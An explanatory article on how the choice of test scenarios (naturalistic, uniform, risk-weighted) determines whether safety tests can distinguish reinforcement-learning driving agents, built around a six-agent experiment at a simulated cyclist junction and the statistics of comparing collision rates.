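# How the choice of test scenarios affects whether reinforcement-learning agents can be told apart in safety tests

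## What does a safety test on a set of scenarios measure?

A scenario-based safety test puts a decision-making system, such as a program that drives a car, through many situations and counts how often something goes wrong. Engineers typically run these tests in simulation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons: real-world testing can be too dangerous while a system is still in development, and the systems are often too complex for a mathematical proof of safety. The result is usually one number per system, such as the share of runs that ended in a collision. That number depends as much on which situations the tester chose as on the system itself.

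### Agents, rewards and episodes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action, and repeats this as the situation changes. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and many papers use "agent" and "policy" interchangeably for a finished system. At each step the agent also receives a reward, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a single number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

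Later rewards usually count for less. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86. This pushes agents to reach their goals quickly, which matters for safety because braking for a cyclist delays the reward for reaching the goal.

An episode is one run, from its starting conditions to the event that ends it. *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated road junction where the agent drives a car to a goal point while a cyclist rides through. The agent receives ten numbers: the position of the goal, and the position and velocity of both the car and the cyclist. Its reward is its progress towards the goal, with separate penalties for leaving the driving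 area and for hitting the cyclist. The episode ends when the car reaches the goal or hits the cyclist. The set-up penalises collisions but does not forbid them, and the designer chooses the size of the penalty.

An on-policy method learns only from data produced by the current version of the policy, so every update needs fresh interaction, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains. An off-policy method can also reuse old experience, including experience from another policy or a human driver. A2C and PPO are common on-policy algorithms, while DQN, DDPG and SAC are off-policy. A model-based method learns to predict how the surroundings will respond to an action and plans with those predictions, whereas a model-free method learns what to do without learning to make such predictions. Ding and colleagues sort their agents into on-policy, off-policy and model-based.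 This grouping is convenient, but the categories overlap because a method can be both model-based and off-policy. *Reinforcement Learning* lists model-based learning as off-policy.

The tester can ignore how the agent learned while the test is running. Corso and colleagues describe the usual approach as black-box testing, in which the tester feeds situations to the finished system and records what it does, without knowing how it works inside. The learning method becomes relevant afterwards, when somebody tries to explain why one agent did better than another.

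### Scenarios and the closed loop

A scenario is the starting conditions, together with the behaviour of other road users or objects, that define one test run. At the junction of Ding and colleagues it is a list of four numbers, or a vector:

*x* = [cyclist's position along one axis, position along the other, velocity along the first axis, velocity along the second]

If the units are metres and seconds, *x* = [12, −4, 0, 3] describes a cyclist who starts 12 metres to the right of the origin and 4 metres below it, riding upwards at 3 metres per second. The cyclist's velocity stays constant, so these four numbers determine where the cyclist is at every moment.

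The variables that define a scenario differ from test to test. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a racing agent, for which a scenario was the shape of the track, and a simulated humanoid robot, for which it was the joint angles of the robot's initial standing pose. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) use the most detailed scenarios of these examples in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, specifying the state of every vehicle and every move of the surrounding traffic from start to finish.

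Except in that last style of description, the scenario does not determine how the run will go, because the agent's actions affect what happens next. In a closed-loop simulation, the simulator takes the agent's action, moves the car, and computes the next observation from the car's new position. Open-loop testing typically compares the path an agent plans with the path a human driver took in a recording, and the agent's actions never change what it observes next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), explains that a small departure from expert driving can carry an agent into situations that were rare in its training, where errors compound until the car leaves its route or crashes. An open-loop score can miss these failures entirely.

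Some tests are more closed-loop than others. In the first version of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, the agent plans once and the simulator plays the plan forward for a few seconds, which *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) regards as open-loop testing with simulation-based scores. The Bench2Drive benchmark is fully closed-loop, and its traffic reacts to the agent. *DriveE2E* (2025) falls between the two, because the agent drives freely and sees the results, but the other vehicles follow recorded paths whatever it does. The cyclist in Ding and colleagues' scenario does not react either, so some of the collisions counted at that junction may be ones that a real cyclist would have braked to avoid.

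### From single runs to a collision rate

The same agent can crash in one run of a scenario and get through the next. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the agent and its surroundings that the tester can neither observe nor control. For a given agent, each scenario *x* therefore has a failure probability *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1. If *f*(*x*) is 0.2, the agent fails in one run out of five on average. The more a scenario description includes, the less is left to chance. Yang and colleagues describe scenarios completely, so each one either contains a crash or does not, and *f*(*x*) is always 0 or 1.

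The other ingredient is the test distribution, *p*(*x*), the rule for how often each possible scenario appears in the test. When failure means collision, the collision rate is the average of *f*(*x*) under *p*(*x*):

collision rate = sum, over all scenarios *x*, of *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

For positions and velocities, which vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Testers don't know *f* for a real agent, so they can't compute this average directly. Instead, they draw scenarios from *p*, run the agent once in each, and divide the number of collisions by the number of runs. The result settles near the true average with enough runs, but this can take very many runs.

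Suppose there are only two scenarios. In A, the cyclist crosses well ahead of the car, and the agent crashes once in 1,000 runs. In B, the cyclist appears close in front of the car, and the agent crashes in 40 percent of runs. Suppose also that B makes up one in 1,000 encounters on real roads. Four testers could then report the following about the same agent.

| How the tester mixes the scenarios | Share of A | Share of B | Collision rate |
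|---|---|---|---|
| As often as on the road | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Weighted towards risk | 10% | 90% | 36% |
| Only the dangerous scenario | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The highest rate is nearly 290 times the lowest, and all four are correct. A collision rate depends on both the agent and the test distribution, so it is almost meaningless if the distribution isn't specified.

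Results at the simulated junction were similar. Before testing any learning agents, Ding and colleagues tested a car controlled by a simple rule-based driver against cyclists from several sources. Averaged over ten routes, the car collided in about 9 percent of scenarios drawn evenly from the whole range, about 35 percent of scenarios that followed hand-written rules from a public driving competition, and 100 percent of scenarios from their own generator. The last figure is unsurprising because they had trained the generator against this same car.

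An agent that hardly moves can also have a low collision rate. Partly for this reason, some evaluations instead report a success rate, which *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines as the share of episodes in which the car reaches its target without a safety-critical infraction. The success rate is also an average over whatever scenarios the test contains.

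### Four kinds of test

In a naturalistic distribution, scenarios appear as often as they do in real use. Researchers have to learn those frequencies from data. Ding and colleagues, for example, fitted their distribution to the recorded paths of road users at German junctions.

Uniform sampling gives every scenario in a defined range the same probability, whatever its real frequency.

Sampling scenarios uniformly and sampling them from recorded traffic produce different distributions. People easily confuse the two because both ignore risk and either could fairly be called "ordinary scenarios". Under uniform sampling, a cyclist riding against the usual flow is as likely as one riding with it. When Ding and colleagues made their generator take account of the recorded data, it stopped producing cyclists who headed the opposite way to the real ones. The result of a uniform test also depends on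 the chosen range. Extending the range to include cyclists 100 metres from the junction would probably lower the collision rate, even with no change in the agent.

Harmless cases can dominate both naturalistic and uniformly drawn scenarios. Yang and colleagues note that dangerous events are rare in naturalistic driving, and at the simulated junction about nine in ten uniformly drawn scenarios ended without a collision. The choice of scenarios seems to have varied by field. Ding and colleagues observed in 2020 that evaluations of "safe" reinforcement-learning algorithms mostly used uniform sampling, while *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2022) found that most driving systems were still tested on naturalistic or hand-designed scenarios.

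A risk-weighted distribution makes riskier scenarios more frequent but can still include milder ones. The notation can be confusing because Yang and colleagues write *p* for the naturalistic distribution and *q* for the riskier one, while Ding and colleagues swap the two letters.

A targeted test set is a fixed collection of scenarios chosen because they are difficult or dangerous. The second version of NAVSIM has one such harder portion, called "navhard". A targeted set comes with no claim about how often its scenarios occur.

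### What the test is for

None of these distributions is right for every safety test, because people run the tests for different reasons. They may want to find failures, estimate how often failures will happen in use, or decide which of several agents is safer.

Sampling scenarios at realistic frequencies is an inefficient way to find failures. Uesato and colleagues show that if the tester knew *f*(*x*), the quickest way to see a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly in the single worst scenario until it failed. That failure can help an engineer debug the agent, but it doesn't show how common failures are and may not lead to the discovery of others. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that search methods tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave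 the rest unexplored.

Estimating how often failures happen in use, which Corso and colleagues consider important for acceptance and certification, requires nearly the opposite kind of test. It has to reach every kind of failure that matters and count each in proportion to its real frequency. Sampling from the naturalistic distribution does this automatically but slowly. Sampling from a riskier distribution is faster but gives the wrong failure rate unless the tester corrects for it. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, warns that probabilities from an accelerated process may mislead. In the two-scenario example, 36 percent is a valid test result but a poor forecast of what will happen on the road.

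Corso and colleagues do not include comparing agents in their list of validation tasks. Uesato and colleagues treat it as an application of estimation. They took 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of its training, estimated each version's failure probability, and picked the version with the lowest estimate. But comparing agents requires only discrimination, meaning that the test shows a difference between agents that really differ, and this does not require an accurate failure rate for every agent.

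A second agent might crash as rarely as the first in scenario A and half as often in B. At road frequencies the two score 0.14 and 0.12 percent, a gap of two collisions in 10,000 runs. On the risk-weighted mix they score 36 and 18 percent, and a few hundred runs would be plenty to tell them apart. The risk-weighted test is clearly better for comparing these two agents, because the second is at least as safe in both scenarios and will come first on any mix that contains B. If each agent is safer in a different scenario, the ranking can depend on the mix. A tester who wants the safer agent for the road then needs their order at road frequencies, whichever distribution the test drew from.

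## What happened when six agents were tested on uniform and on risk-weighted scenarios?

Ding and colleagues tested six trained agents on both kinds of scenario at the simulated junction. The agents' results were nearly the same on uniformly drawn scenarios but differed widely on risk-weighted ones. They then retrained the agents on risky scenarios and repeated both tests. They first posted the work in September 2020 and published it in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in April 2021.

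### The task and the six agents

The junction is in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. The agent receives the cyclist's exact position and velocity instead of a camera image, so any avoidable collision is caused by its decisions rather than by errors in perception.

As a formula, the agent's reward is:

*R*(*x*) = *r*<sub>g</sub> + *r*<sub>s</sub> × *I*<sub>s</sub>(*x*) + *r*<sub>c</sub> × *I*<sub>c</sub>(*x*)

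Here *r*<sub>g</sub> is the reduction in the car's distance to the goal. *I*<sub>s</sub> equals 1 if the car enters the non-driving area and 0 if it doesn't, and *I*<sub>c</sub> is defined the same way for hitting the cyclist. The penalties for these two events are *r*<sub>s</sub> and *r*<sub>c</sub>, both negative.

Suppose the goal is 40 metres away, each metre of progress earns one point, and a collision costs 20 points and ends the episode. A car that reaches the goal safely earns 40. A car that hits the cyclist after 30 metres earns 10. A car that brakes after 15 metres and never sets off again earns 15 and has no collisions. Ding and colleagues plot both the reward and the collision rate, which makes it harder for an agent to look good by standing still.

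The six agents use well-known learning methods, most of which are still in use for driving research.

| Agent | How it learns | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Off-policy; estimates the long-run reward of each available action and usually takes the best | Acceleration |
| A2C | On-policy; makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected | Acceleration |
| PPO | On-policy; works like A2C but limits how much one update can change the policy | Throttle and steering |
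| DDPG | Off-policy; learns a single best action for each situation | Throttle and steering |
| SAC | Off-policy; learns a spread of actions and earns extra reward for staying partly random | Throttle and steering |
| Model-based | Learns to predict what will happen next and plans with those predictions | Throttle and steering |

Because of the difference shown in the last column, not all six agents can fairly be compared. DQN and A2C choose from a fixed list of actions that affect only the car's acceleration, while a separate controller steers along a preset route. They can brake for the cyclist but can't swerve, and they have little opportunity to leave the road. The other four agents also have to learn steering, which gives them another way to avoid a collision but also another way to fail. Ding and colleagues therefore warn against comparing DQN and A2C with the rest, and show all six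 together only because the agents share the same reward. The experiment supports two separate comparisons of learning methods, one between DQN and A2C and one among the other four agents.

### Two training sets and two tests

Ding and colleagues call the uniformly drawn scenarios "uniform risk scenarios" (URS), a name that is a little misleading because the risk varies between scenarios. They use the label MRS for scenarios from their own generator, a neural network that produces encounters with a cyclist more often the riskier they are.

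The researchers had trained this network against the rule-based driver and do not describe a separate generator for each learning agent, so all six agents apparently faced scenarios that were dangerous for a different driver. This makes the test fairer, since none of the six was the target. It also means that the six need not match the rule-based driver's 100 percent collision rate. If they had matched it, the risky test would have been as uninformative as a test that every agent passes.

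With two ways to train and two ways to test, there are four combinations.

| Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform scenarios | Uniform scenarios | Final rewards and collision rates are similar across agents |
| Uniform scenarios | Risky scenarios | Agents differ greatly |
| Risky scenarios | Risky scenarios | Plotted, but with no stated gain or loss from risky training |
| Risky scenarios | Uniform scenarios | Results are similar to those after uniform training |

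Ding and colleagues present these results as learning curves, which plot an agent's reward and collision rate during training. They don't include a table of the six agents' final collision rates. "Similar" and "differ greatly" are therefore judgements about how far apart the curves lie, made without a statistical test. The gaps are visibly much wider on the risky test, but the text doesn't give the numbers needed to calculate how many times wider.

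### The same agents on two tests

The strongest evidence comes from the agents trained on uniform scenarios, which Ding and colleagues tested on both distributions. Neither the learning algorithm nor the training data changed between the two tests, so the wider gaps must come from the scenarios or from chance in the test runs.

The difference in controls between the agents does little to weaken this result, which concerns whether a test can detect differences between six agents. It would matter if the aim were to decide whether DQN is better than SAC. An agent that can only speed up and slow down is certainly different from one that also steers, but even this difference did not show clearly in the final scores on the uniform test.

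Chance is harder to rule out. Some of the extra spread on the risky test could be noise, because a collision rate near 50 percent varies more from sample to sample than one near 10 percent. Noise seems unlikely to account for most of the extra spread, since Ding and colleagues describe the discrepancy as great, but checking this would require the number of test runs behind each point on the curves, which their description of the experiment doesn't give.

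The result also does not directly measure safety on real roads, because neither test presented scenarios at their real-world frequencies. An agent that does best on the risk-weighted test is better at handling the kinds of dangerous encounters the generator produces, but it may not have the fewest collisions when scenarios occur as often as they do on real roads.

### Did training on risky scenarios make the agents worse elsewhere?

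An agent that trains mostly on dangerous encounters could learn to brake for every cyclist, or forget how to handle an ordinary crossing. To check for this, Ding and colleagues tested the risk-trained agents on uniform scenarios. The results were similar to those of the agents trained on uniform scenarios, and the researchers conclude that the risk-trained agents did not lose their ability to generalise.

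This is encouraging, but the same uniform test had failed to show clear differences between six agents. A test that can't separate DDPG from PPO may also miss a difference between two versions of PPO. If training on risky scenarios raised an agent's collision rate on uniform scenarios from a hypothetical 9 percent to 10 percent, the two learning curves would probably look the same.

The uniform test is better at detecting excessive caution. Most uniform scenarios are easy, so an agent that had become much too cautious would make less progress in most of them, and its average reward would drop visibly. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that training on risky scenarios did not produce agents that refuse to drive, but weaker evidence that it did not change the rate of their rare collisions.

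Later researchers have run this check on recorded traffic instead of uniform draws. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026), for instance, tests agents on 200 unmodified traffic scenarios held out from training and includes a control agent trained only on unmodified traffic.

### Did it make them better at risky scenarios?

Ding and colleagues also tested the risk-trained agents on risky scenarios. They plot the results but do not say whether the training helped on this test or which algorithms gained most.

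Even a clear improvement would be hard to interpret, because the training and test scenarios came from the same generator. An agent's collision rate could fall because it became better at avoiding cyclists in general, or because it learned the particular kinds of encounter that this generator tends to produce. To distinguish the two, a tester would need risky scenarios from another source, such as a second generator or records of real crashes, but Ding and colleagues used only their own generator for this part of the work.

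The concern is realistic. *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025) used a larger version of the same design, training A2C agents on different kinds of traffic scenario and then testing them on all of them. Agents trained on a single kind did well on that kind but generalised poorly to the others. An agent trained on a mixture of recorded traffic and synthetic scenarios, including easy ones, reached its goal in more than 69 percent of runs on every test. Ding and colleagues' agents coped with the move from risky to uniform scenarios, so they had not simply memorised a few dangerous encounters. But most uniform scenarios are easy, so this is weak evidence that the agents can handle unfamiliar danger.

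### Why some agents did better than others

Ding and colleagues found that the model-based agent had the highest reward and the lowest collision rate. SAC and DDPG performed similarly, though SAC learned faster and finished with a higher reward. The on-policy agents, A2C and PPO, did poorly, and PPO was especially unstable in risky scenarios. The researchers offer an explanation for each finding, but they didn't test any of the explanations experimentally, and some fit the results better than others.

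The explanation offered for the model-based agent's performance is the way it divides the task. One part predicts the next state, and the other chooses actions using a cost function that the designers fixed in advance. If the predictions are accurate, the agent can predict a collision and plan to avoid it.

That makes sense, but this junction suits such an agent unusually well. The cyclist is very easy to predict because they never turn, brake or speed up, and the agent knows their exact velocity. The fixed cost function may also have helped. If it penalises getting close to the cyclist, the agent starts out knowing something the other five have to learn by crashing. Its lead could come from planning, the cyclist's predictability or the cost function. To separate these effects, the tests would need at least a cyclist who reacts to the car and a version of the agent that has to learn its costs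 from the same reward as the other agents.

Off-policy agents such as SAC store past experience in a replay buffer, so a near miss from an hour ago can still influence the next update. The on-policy agents PPO and A2C have no such buffer. Ding and colleagues suggest that this makes them unstable when each scenario may be very different from the one before.

The agents did not all use the same controls, so A2C can fairly be compared only with DQN, and PPO only with DDPG, SAC and the model-based agent. The general claim about on-policy learning therefore rests on one on-policy agent in each group, which is thin evidence. PPO also differs from SAC in much more than memory, including how it explores and how it updates its policy. A direct test would shrink only SAC's replay buffer and check whether its performance in risky scenarios falls towards PPO's. Another would give PPO many more scenarios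 per update, so that each update covers a wider range of encounters.

Memory can't explain the gap between SAC and DDPG, since both have a replay buffer. Ding and colleagues blame exploration, which means trying actions that the agent does not yet believe are best. They write that DDPG often explores badly and that its "ε-greedy" method, which occasionally takes a random action, can make it unstable. But DDPG usually explores by adding random noise to its chosen action, while the ε-greedy method belongs to agents such as DQN that choose from a list of actions. Either the researchers used an unusual version of DDPG or they described its exploration loosely. Poor exploration may still explain the gap, since it is a well-known weakness of DDPG.

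### One training run can mislead

All these explanations assume that the order of the agents reflects their algorithms, but it might also reflect luck in training. A reinforcement-learning agent starts from random settings and makes random choices as it explores, and a number called the random seed determines both. Training the same algorithm with a different seed produces a different agent, which may be noticeably better or worse.

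*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an experiment that trained TRPO, an on-policy method closely related to PPO, ten times to make a simulated two-legged robot run, changing only the seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed so much that a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, as though they came from different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) shows learning curves for two supposedly different algorithms whose confidence intervals barely overlap, even though the two perform equally well.

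*CRAX* (2026), a more recent benchmark for safe reinforcement-learning methods, has the same difficulty. Three training runs per method were too few to rank the methods, because their confidence bands overlapped for most of training. Most of the gain in precision came from the first few additional runs, and on most tasks going beyond five added little. Small samples could also look more reliable than they were. On two tasks the confidence interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three had happened to agree.

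Ding and colleagues do not say in their description of the experiment how many times they trained each agent. By comparison, *RCG* (2025), which also trains driving agents on risky scenarios and tests them on normal and hard ones, reports using four seeds. If Ding and colleagues trained each agent only once at the junction, PPO's poor performance there might come from one unlucky run. Even if they trained each agent several times, readers would need to know the number of runs to judge the gaps between the curves.

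This uncertainty affects some results more than others. Ding and colleagues ran the same uniformly trained agents through both tests. If bad luck in training made the PPO agent a worse driver, a good test should reveal that. The finding that risky scenarios separated the agents more clearly therefore doesn't depend on whether another PPO agent would have done better.

The measured effect of risky training is much more sensitive to chance, because a tester has to compare agents from separate training runs. Some of the difference between a uniformly trained SAC agent and a risk-trained one could come from the random seed. Comparing how much two algorithms gain from risky training would be even less reliable, because it involves four separately trained agents and chance can affect each one.

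### How general is the result?

The experiment used one kind of encounter in one simulator, and another environment could easily change the agents' ranking. A swerving cyclist would be harder to predict, so the model-based agent might lose its lead. Camera input would favour whichever agent learned best from images.

Ding and colleagues caution that their conclusions about the learning algorithms might hold only in this environment, and that a proper comparison would need several others. They are less cautious about their generator, which they consider "proven to be more insightful than the uniform sampler". Testing the same six agents on both distributions supports that claim for those agents at this junction. It can't show that risky scenarios will separate agents elsewhere or rank them correctly.

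## Why do ordinary scenarios make different agents look alike?

Suppose 2 percent of the scenarios in a test are hazardous. Agent A crashes in 10 percent of the hazardous ones and agent B in 30 percent, and neither ever crashes in the other 98 percent. B is the worse driver, but if a tester runs each agent through 100 scenarios drawn at random from the test, there is a 45 percent chance that neither crashes.

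Ordinary scenarios make different agents look alike for two reasons. Most of these scenarios are harmless, so averaging over them shrinks a large difference between agents to a small one, an effect called dilution. Sampling noise, which comes from chance in which scenarios are drawn and how each run goes, then hides the small difference that remains. More runs reduce the noise but don't undo the dilution.

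### How averaging shrinks a difference

An agent's collision rate is the average of its failure probability *f*(*x*) under the test distribution *p*(*x*). When both agents face the same distribution, the difference between their rates is an average too:

rate of A − rate of B = sum, over all scenarios *x*, of *p*(*x*) × [*f*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) − *f*<sub>B</sub>(*x*)]

The part in square brackets is zero wherever the agents are equally safe. In the example, those scenarios make up 98 percent of the probability but add nothing to the sum. The hazardous scenarios contribute 0.02 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −0.004, so a gap of 20 percentage points in those scenarios becomes a gap of 0.4 points overall, with A at 0.2 percent and B at 0.6 percent.

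Harmless scenarios dilute the differences between agents in the same way whether the test scenarios come from recorded traffic or from uniform sampling; only the share of hazardous scenarios changes. Most of the uniformly sampled scenarios at Ding and colleagues' junction were harmless, which is a likely reason their six agents scored so similarly there.

Dilution also affects robot tests. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested software that takes over a robot arm when the arm seems to have stalled. Their averages include successful runs in which the software never took over. They point out that this makes a result of "no difference detected" more likely.

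In the example, adding non-hazardous scenarios lowers both agents' crash rates but doesn't change the ratio between them, so B still crashes three times as often as A. The ratio shrinks if the agents also share some failures. Suppose both crash in 1 percent of the non-hazardous scenarios as well, perhaps because the simulator's cyclists ride into stationary cars. The rates become 1.18 percent for A and 1.58 percent for B, so B's rate is only about a third higher.

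The result from ordinary scenarios is still correct. If hazards make up 2 percent of real encounters, the true difference on the road is 0.4 percentage points. That small gap can matter a great deal once an agent is in wide use, because it amounts to 4,000 extra collisions over a million encounters.

Differences can also cancel in the formula. If A is safer in some scenarios and B in others, the positive and negative terms can add up to nearly zero, and more runs from the same distribution won't reveal the cancellation.

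### How many runs does it take?

Before a test, the tester can estimate how many runs each agent needs. This requires two choices. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when the agents are equally safe, and testers usually set it at 5 percent. The power is the chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size, and 80 percent is a common choice. With these values, the approximate number of runs per agent is:

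*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)²

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two collision rates in that test. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. The term in square brackets measures how much the outcome of a single run varies by chance. Because the gap between the rates is squared, halving it quadruples the number of runs needed if nothing else changes.

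The formula gives about 3,900 runs per agent for the ordinary test (7.84 × (0.001996 + 0.005964) / 0.004²) and about 59 for hazardous scenarios alone (7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.2²).

| Test | Collision rate of A | Collision rate of B | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenarios, 2% hazardous | 0.2% | 0.6% | About 3,900 |
| The same, plus shared failures in 1% of the other scenarios | 1.18% | 1.58% | About 13,300 |
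| Half hazardous | 5% | 15% | About 137 |
| Only hazardous | 10% | 30% | About 59 |

The ordinary test needs 66 times as many runs as the hazardous one, mostly because few of its scenarios are hazardous. Among 3,900 ordinary scenarios, about 78 are hazardous, which is not far above the 59 runs the hazardous test needs. In the other 3,800 or so, neither agent can crash, so the tester learns nothing about which is safer. If 1 percent of scenarios were hazardous instead of 2, the ordinary test would need about 7,800 runs per agent.

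Failures that both agents share, such as unavoidable collisions, leave the gap between their scores at 0.4 points but add random variation to each score. This more than triples the number of runs needed to tell the agents apart. Removing unavoidable collisions from the test, or at least counting them separately, may help more than buying more computing time.

Too few runs can also put the agents in the wrong order. A averages one collision in 500 ordinary scenarios and B averages three, but B still has about a 22 percent chance of doing as well as A or better in a test of that size.

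Real agents can differ even more than A and B do and still look alike in a short test. Uesato and colleagues measured five agents in their racing simulator. The weakest crashed about once in 200 episodes and the strongest about once in 2,700. Even the weakest would have about a 60 percent chance of getting through 100 episodes without a crash.

The formula is a planning tool and is only approximate when it predicts few collisions. The tester also has to guess both rates in advance. The figure of 59 depends on already knowing which scenarios are hazardous, and a test restricted to those scenarios can't detect failures in the 98 percent presumed safe.

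### What does a perfect score prove?

If an agent fails each run independently with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For small *p* this is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. So after *n* runs with no failures, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

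If an agent gets through 500 ordinary scenarios without a failure, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 0.6 percent. B fails at about that rate, so even B would get through all 500 without a failure about once in 20 attempts. If neither agent fails, the same upper limit applies to both and the tester can't rank them.

Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid robot agent. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Random testing had still not identified the best versions after 500,000 episodes, more than the agent's training had taken.

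To find out how reliable the 50 versions were, the researchers ran each through 160,000 episodes, for a total of 8 million episodes and 231 days of processor time. Two versions still never failed. The researchers assigned these two a failure rate of 1 in 160,000, which they called conservative. It is conservative compared with assuming zero, but by the rule of three, 160,000 episodes without a failure only rule out rates above about 1 in 53,000.

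Uesato and colleagues also note that showing a failure rate to be below some value ε takes at least 1/ε runs. An agent that fails at exactly that rate still has a 37 percent chance of completing 1/ε runs without a failure. For 95 percent confidence, the tester needs about three times as many runs, all without a failure. Their example is a car that must crash less than once per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million miles without a crash.

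Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument about real cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers at the time had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate of self-driving cars to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

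These figures are for a car that stays the same throughout, but a developer would surely update the software many times in 12 years. The miles also have to resemble the driving that the claim is about, because even a long clean record on empty motorways is very little evidence of how the car handles city junctions.

### Using the same scenarios for both agents

The calculations above assume that each agent faces its own random draw of scenarios. By chance, B's 3,900 scenarios might include 90 hazardous ones and A's only 65, which would exaggerate the gap. Running both agents on the same scenarios removes this source of variation.

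When agents A and B run the same scenario, there are four possible outcomes: neither crashes, both crash, only A crashes, or only B crashes. The difference between their collision rates depends only on the last two, because the other outcomes affect both rates equally. McNemar's test therefore uses only the scenarios on which the agents disagree. If the agents are equally safe, each disagreement is equally likely to be a crash by A or by B.

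Suppose B alone crashes in 10 scenarios and A alone in 2. Twelve tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven about 4 percent of the time, so the difference is significant at the 5 percent level, whether the test had 200 scenarios or 20,000.

With so few disagreements, the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents design neutron instruments, uses the exact form of McNemar's test because the chi-square approximation is unreliable when disagreements are few. It also reports the number of disagreements alongside the p-value. Reporting this number would help in safety tests too, since a result that rests on 12 scenarios can look much more solid when the report mentions only the thousands of runs.

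How much pairing helps depends on whether the same scenarios are hard for both agents. In the example, suppose that B crashes in every scenario where A does, plus some others, and that chance plays no part in individual runs. The tester then needs about 2,000 shared scenarios instead of 3,900 for each agent. If every hazardous scenario is equally hard and each crash is a matter of chance, the number only drops to about 3,300. Pairing is worth doing, but it only reduces noise. Even in the better case, most scenarios still can't distinguish A from B.

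Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, reaches the same conclusion for economic simulations, where two systems can share the random seed that determines chance events. Sharing seeds gives a comparison with lower variance than independent runs when the systems' results tend to rise and fall together, but not otherwise.

Testing two agents on the same scenarios helps less when the agents choose their actions partly at random. Sheng and colleagues ran the same robot policy three times on each starting scene. Depending on the task, the three runs gave different outcomes on 39 to 60 percent of scenes. On a hammering task, 43 percent of failed runs succeeded when repeated. A tester who saw a second agent succeed where the first had failed could easily conclude that the second was better, when the first might also have succeeded on another try.

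The differences between reruns came from randomness in the policy's actions, not from the simulator. When Sheng and colleagues also fixed the random numbers used to choose those actions, three repeats gave matching results on all 100 scenes they checked. They kept the randomness in the main experiment because a policy in real use would have it too, and they used plain reruns to measure how often outcomes changed through randomness alone.

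Repeating scenes can also mislead, because three runs on one scene provide less information than three runs on different scenes. McNemar's test treats every pair of runs as independent, so repeated scenes can make its p-values too small. Sheng and colleagues relied mainly on confidence intervals calculated by resampling whole scenes, keeping each scene's repeats together.

Scores from earlier runs are also a poor basis for comparison. In eleven launches on the same scenes with identical code, the robot policy's success rate varied by 14.5 percentage points. This was more than Sheng and colleagues expected from chance, and they did not identify the cause. For physical robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, recommend matching the starting states and running the agents' trials in random or alternating order, so that a change in the lighting or a motor during the day affects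 both agents about equally.

### Stopping early

With an ordinary significance test, it is a mistake to check the results after every run and stop as soon as one agent is clearly ahead. Each check at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so repeated checks raise the overall chance of one above 5 percent.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this in simulation. Applying a standard fixed-size test after every trial raised the false-alarm rate above its stated limit. The paper's method, STEP, lets the tester check after every trial. The tester first chooses a maximum number of runs and a total false-alarm rate. For each stage of the test, STEP works out in advance which pairs of success counts are uneven enough to justify stopping. The false-alarm rate allowed so far rises by an equal amount at each stage,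 up to the chosen total, so the test as a whole stays within the limit.

In a towel-folding experiment with a real robot, one policy succeeded in 56 percent of 50 trials and the other in 92 percent. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials per policy with a maximum of 50, and after 23 with a maximum of 500, so raising the maximum tenfold would have added only four trials per policy.

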